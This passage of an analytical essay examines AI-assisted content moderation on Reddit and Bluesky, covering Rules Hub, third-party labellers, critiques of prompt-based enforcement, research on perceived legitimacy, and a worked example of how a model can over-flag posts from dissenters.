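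Moderators choose which rules the system enforces and whether it sends a suspected violation to their queue, filters it or removes it. They can test a rule on older posts before turning it on, and logs help them see why the system acted. Hutchinson (2026) warned in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* that false positives could increase as people assess fewer posts themselves, although Reddit says it will keep a high level of human oversight.

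Reddit extended Rules Hub to newly created subreddits in August 2026. The latest expansion began on September 9, according to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements. It added communities with no Automod settings and moderators who had recently joined an early access programme. Reddit says the tool is not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

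This order is cautious, but it means that the communities getting automatic access often have the least history to test a rule against. A three-week-old forum has few past decisions. Its moderators can preview a rule on sample content, which may show whether the model applies the wording correctly, but not whether the rule matches local practice, because the forum hasn't developed one yet.

Rules Hub also couldn't enforce every rule a community set. In *Reddit mods*, Scott relayed one moderator's complaint that it could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. Reddit's vice-president for community conceded that the tool was "not even close" to replacing Automod. One subreddit's experience doesn't show how well the tool worked in others, and the September update let the model handle some rules it previously couldn't.

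That update shows why a community needs repeated tests. Reddit said that some inactive rules might become active, and promised to contact affected communities first. A rule could therefore start removing comments even though moderators had not changed it. Advance notice lets moderators rerun their old cases, if they have kept any.

Reddit controls the model and sets the site-wide rules. According to Releasebot, the company said in July 2026 that it had extended automated enforcement against hate and violence to all English text on the site, and that the average time between detection and enforcement had fallen below five seconds. A subreddit can ban more than Reddit does, but its rules can't protect a post that Reddit's own system removes.

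Reddit reported that this system took over 200% more enforcement actions and cut false positives by over 40%. The second figure is ambiguous. If the share of removals that were wrong fell by 40% while removals tripled, the number of wrongful removals rose by about 80% (3 × 0.6 = 1.8). If the number itself fell by 40%, the improvement was much larger. A community judging how often the site overrides its standard would need to know which figure Reddit meant.

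Running an independent model is also becoming harder. Reddit is moving outside apps and bots onto its own Developer Platform and plans to end the remaining public access to its data interface in March 2027. Reddit cites scraping and automated abuse as reasons and has offered $1 million to help developers move, The Next Web reported. A subreddit that wanted to use a small model trained on its own decisions would have to connect it through Reddit's platform.

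### Bluesky's labelling services

Bluesky separates labelling a post from deciding what to do about it. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) explains that anyone can run a moderation service and users can choose which services to subscribe to. A service, or "labeller", attaches labels to posts or accounts. Subscribers decide whether the app hides posts with a given label, puts a warning over them or just shows the label.

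This suits a dispute like the one over the bathroom video. A labeller could mark posts that misgender someone, and people who wanted to avoid those posts could subscribe to it. Others would see the caption without a label. Unlike on Facebook, neither group would have to persuade the other.

| Who controls it | Rules Hub on Reddit | An independent labeller on Bluesky |
|---|---|---|
| Local rules | The subreddit's moderators | Whoever runs the labeller |
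| The model, if there is one | Reddit | Whoever runs the labeller |
| What happens to a flagged post | The moderators, for the whole subreddit | Each subscriber, for their own view |
| Site-wide rules | Reddit | Bluesky |

The evidence on how many people use independent labellers is old and indirect. Bluesky opened the system to outside labellers on March 15, 2024, and 62 accounts had announced themselves as labellers by May 1, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024). That is quick growth, but the figure counts labellers, not subscribers. Bluesky's official labeller has a large advantage because it applies by default to nearly 40 million users, whereas people have to find an independent labeller and subscribe to it.

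The costs are also uncertain. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) interviewed people who run custom feeds on Bluesky, which are also run by volunteers but select posts instead of labelling them. Free tools met many of their needs, and some of them asked for donations to cover premium tools. One creator estimated earning $2,000 to $3,000 in a year and gave about half to related development projects, but some of the outside tools that creators relied on were not financially sustainable. A labeller that ran a language model on every new post would probably cost more than most feeds, and its operators would also have to handle complaints from the people it labelled.

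Each new labeller also adds to the load on Bluesky's central systems, because the component that prepares posts for the app subscribes to every known labeller and has to store all of their labels.

A volunteer labeller using a language model may improve on Bluesky's official service most in speed. The median delay for the official "porn" label was 7.1 seconds in 2025, but for "rude", which relies more on human judgment, it was 8.4 days. Most readers of an argument will have seen it long before then. A model could label it within seconds, though models don't always agree on what counts as rude.

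Users' freedom to choose has limits. Bluesky can take a post down for everyone, and it runs separate labellers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with legal or regulatory demands. People who connect from those countries get the local labeller automatically and can't change its settings. These labellers have applied few labels so far. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* counted 68 from the German labeller, 31 from the Turkish one, 16 from the Brazilian one, and none from the Indian or Russian ones.

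### Whether a written prompt is enough

Neumann and colleagues argue that a community can't secure its self-government by giving its rules to a model. Some of their reasons are technical. A developer's instructions outrank the community's, and hostile posts can manipulate a model. But their main argument is that moderators do more than apply rules. Moderators also discuss hard cases, hear appeals and notice when a word has changed its meaning, and those discussions gradually change the rules.

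Neumann and colleagues argue that if a model makes the routine decisions, moderators lose the experience they need to write good rules. Moderators may also reword rules to prevent the model's mistakes, until the guidelines contain only what the model can apply. If they fear that people will get around the prompt, they may keep it secret, and the model will then enforce a hidden rule that differs from the public one. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist people, because a model can't take responsibility for a decision.

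The argument about lost expertise is plausible, but they don't test it. They also compare the model with moderators who have time to deliberate, which many don't. Reddit reports that its moderators removed over 81 million posts and comments in one reporting period, 68.6% of them through automated systems such as Automod. For many subreddits, the realistic alternative to a language model is therefore a list of banned words, perhaps written years ago by a moderator who has since left.

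Consistency is another advantage of using a model. Moderators sometimes contradict one another, as they did in the subreddits that Alipour and colleagues studied. With a single model, decisions don't depend on which moderator is on duty, but any political slant the model has affects every post.

A forum can get some of both benefits by letting the model sort comments while moderators decide the difficult ones and regularly read a random sample of the easy ones. Reading 50 comments a day at 30 seconds each takes 25 minutes. This would keep moderators familiar with ordinary decisions, which reviewing only borderline cases doesn't do. It doesn't solve the problem of who controls the model, which moderators on Reddit can't solve themselves.

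### Whom people trust to decide

People's trust in a moderator depends heavily on whether they like its decision. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users four moderation decisions each. They chose nine posts, nearly all among the most disputed in a pilot survey, and randomly varied whether the post stayed up and whether the decision supposedly came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants rated each decision on five questions about satisfaction, trust, fairness and authority, which together gave a scale 20 points wide.

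Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 higher than juries. The other differences between the four were too small to establish. Agreement with the outcome mattered far more. Moving from strong disagreement to strong agreement raised the rating by about 7.4 points.

When participants compared the four directly, 51% named the algorithm as the most impartial, often because it has no beliefs or agenda. But 34% named it as the least trustworthy, close to the 35% who chose the contractor, and half of those critics said it lacked human understanding. A platform that defends its model only by saying it is neutral would not address that complaint.

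The low rating for juries is a problem for proposals such as jury learning, whose authority depends on choosing jurors visibly. Many participants feared that jurors would impose their own opinions, or objected to random selection. However, the experiment tested juries of strangers on Facebook, and Pan and colleagues deliberately left out community moderation. People might be more willing to trust a jury of members of their own forum, particularly if they had helped write the rules.

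There is little evidence on whether Republicans and Democrats trust AI moderators differently. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, political affiliation was related to ratings overall, and independents and conservatives tended to give lower ratings than liberals, but no difference between any two groups was statistically significant. Only about 29 participants were conservative. The analysis also didn't test whether politics affected ratings of some processes more than others, so it can't show that conservatives distrust algorithms in particular. In written answers, some participants assumed that experts would have a liberal bias.

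It is also unclear whether people trust volunteers more than companies. Cai and colleagues found that when a moderator permanently banned someone for a post about terrorism, participants rated the fairness of the decision 4.72 out of 5 on company-moderated Twitter and 4.39 on volunteer-moderated Reddit. The invented posts again differed between the platforms, and none of the decisions involved AI.

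### Members who disagree and people outside

A model can follow a community's agreed standard and still wrongly flag dissenters far more often than other members. Suppose that 1,000 of the forum's 10,000 daily comments defend an unpopular political position, and that 2% of them break a rule, the same share as elsewhere. If the model flags 8% of the permitted comments in this group, that is 78 false positives. The other 118 false positives fall on 8,820 permitted comments from everyone else, a rate of 1.3%. The model is six times as likely to flag a permitted comment if it comes from a dissenter, yet the forum's overall false positive rate is still 2%.

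A community can find out whether its model makes more mistakes on dissenting opinions only by calculating error rates separately for dissenting and majority posts, and by including dissenters among the people who label the test cases. If dissenters are left out, the majority may label an unwelcome opinion as trolling, and the test will count the model's mistake as a correct decision.

How much a community owes its dissenters probably depends on what kind of community it is. A forum for supporters of one party can reasonably remove arguments for another, and people who want that debate can go elsewhere. The same rule is harder to defend in a city's main forum. A resident who leaves it loses access to local news and neighbours, and a new forum with better rules would start with no audience. Its rules should restrict how people argue and not which side they take, as far as that distinction can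 be made.

Members' agreement does not justify a rule that harms people outside the community. For example, a forum might vote unanimously to allow posting the home address of a stranger, who had no vote. Political speech often raises such cases, and site-wide rules are the usual protection. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* found that violent death wishes against political leaders were the most common content in posts that Bluesky's official service took down. A voluntary label would have done little to reduce the danger, because the people most likely to act on a threat are unlikely to subscribe to a service that hides it.

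Threats and home addresses are fairly easy cases because people can recognize the harm without accepting the politics of the community or its opponents. The bathroom video is harder because whether people see a harm depends on their politics. The woman in the footage may belong to none of the communities that share it, and she can't undo the exposure by hiding the post from her own feed. Some people would call that a harm to an outsider and want a site-wide ban. Others would say that a ban lets outsiders veto a political argument. A platform still has to decide which view is right, even if it leaves everything else to its communities.
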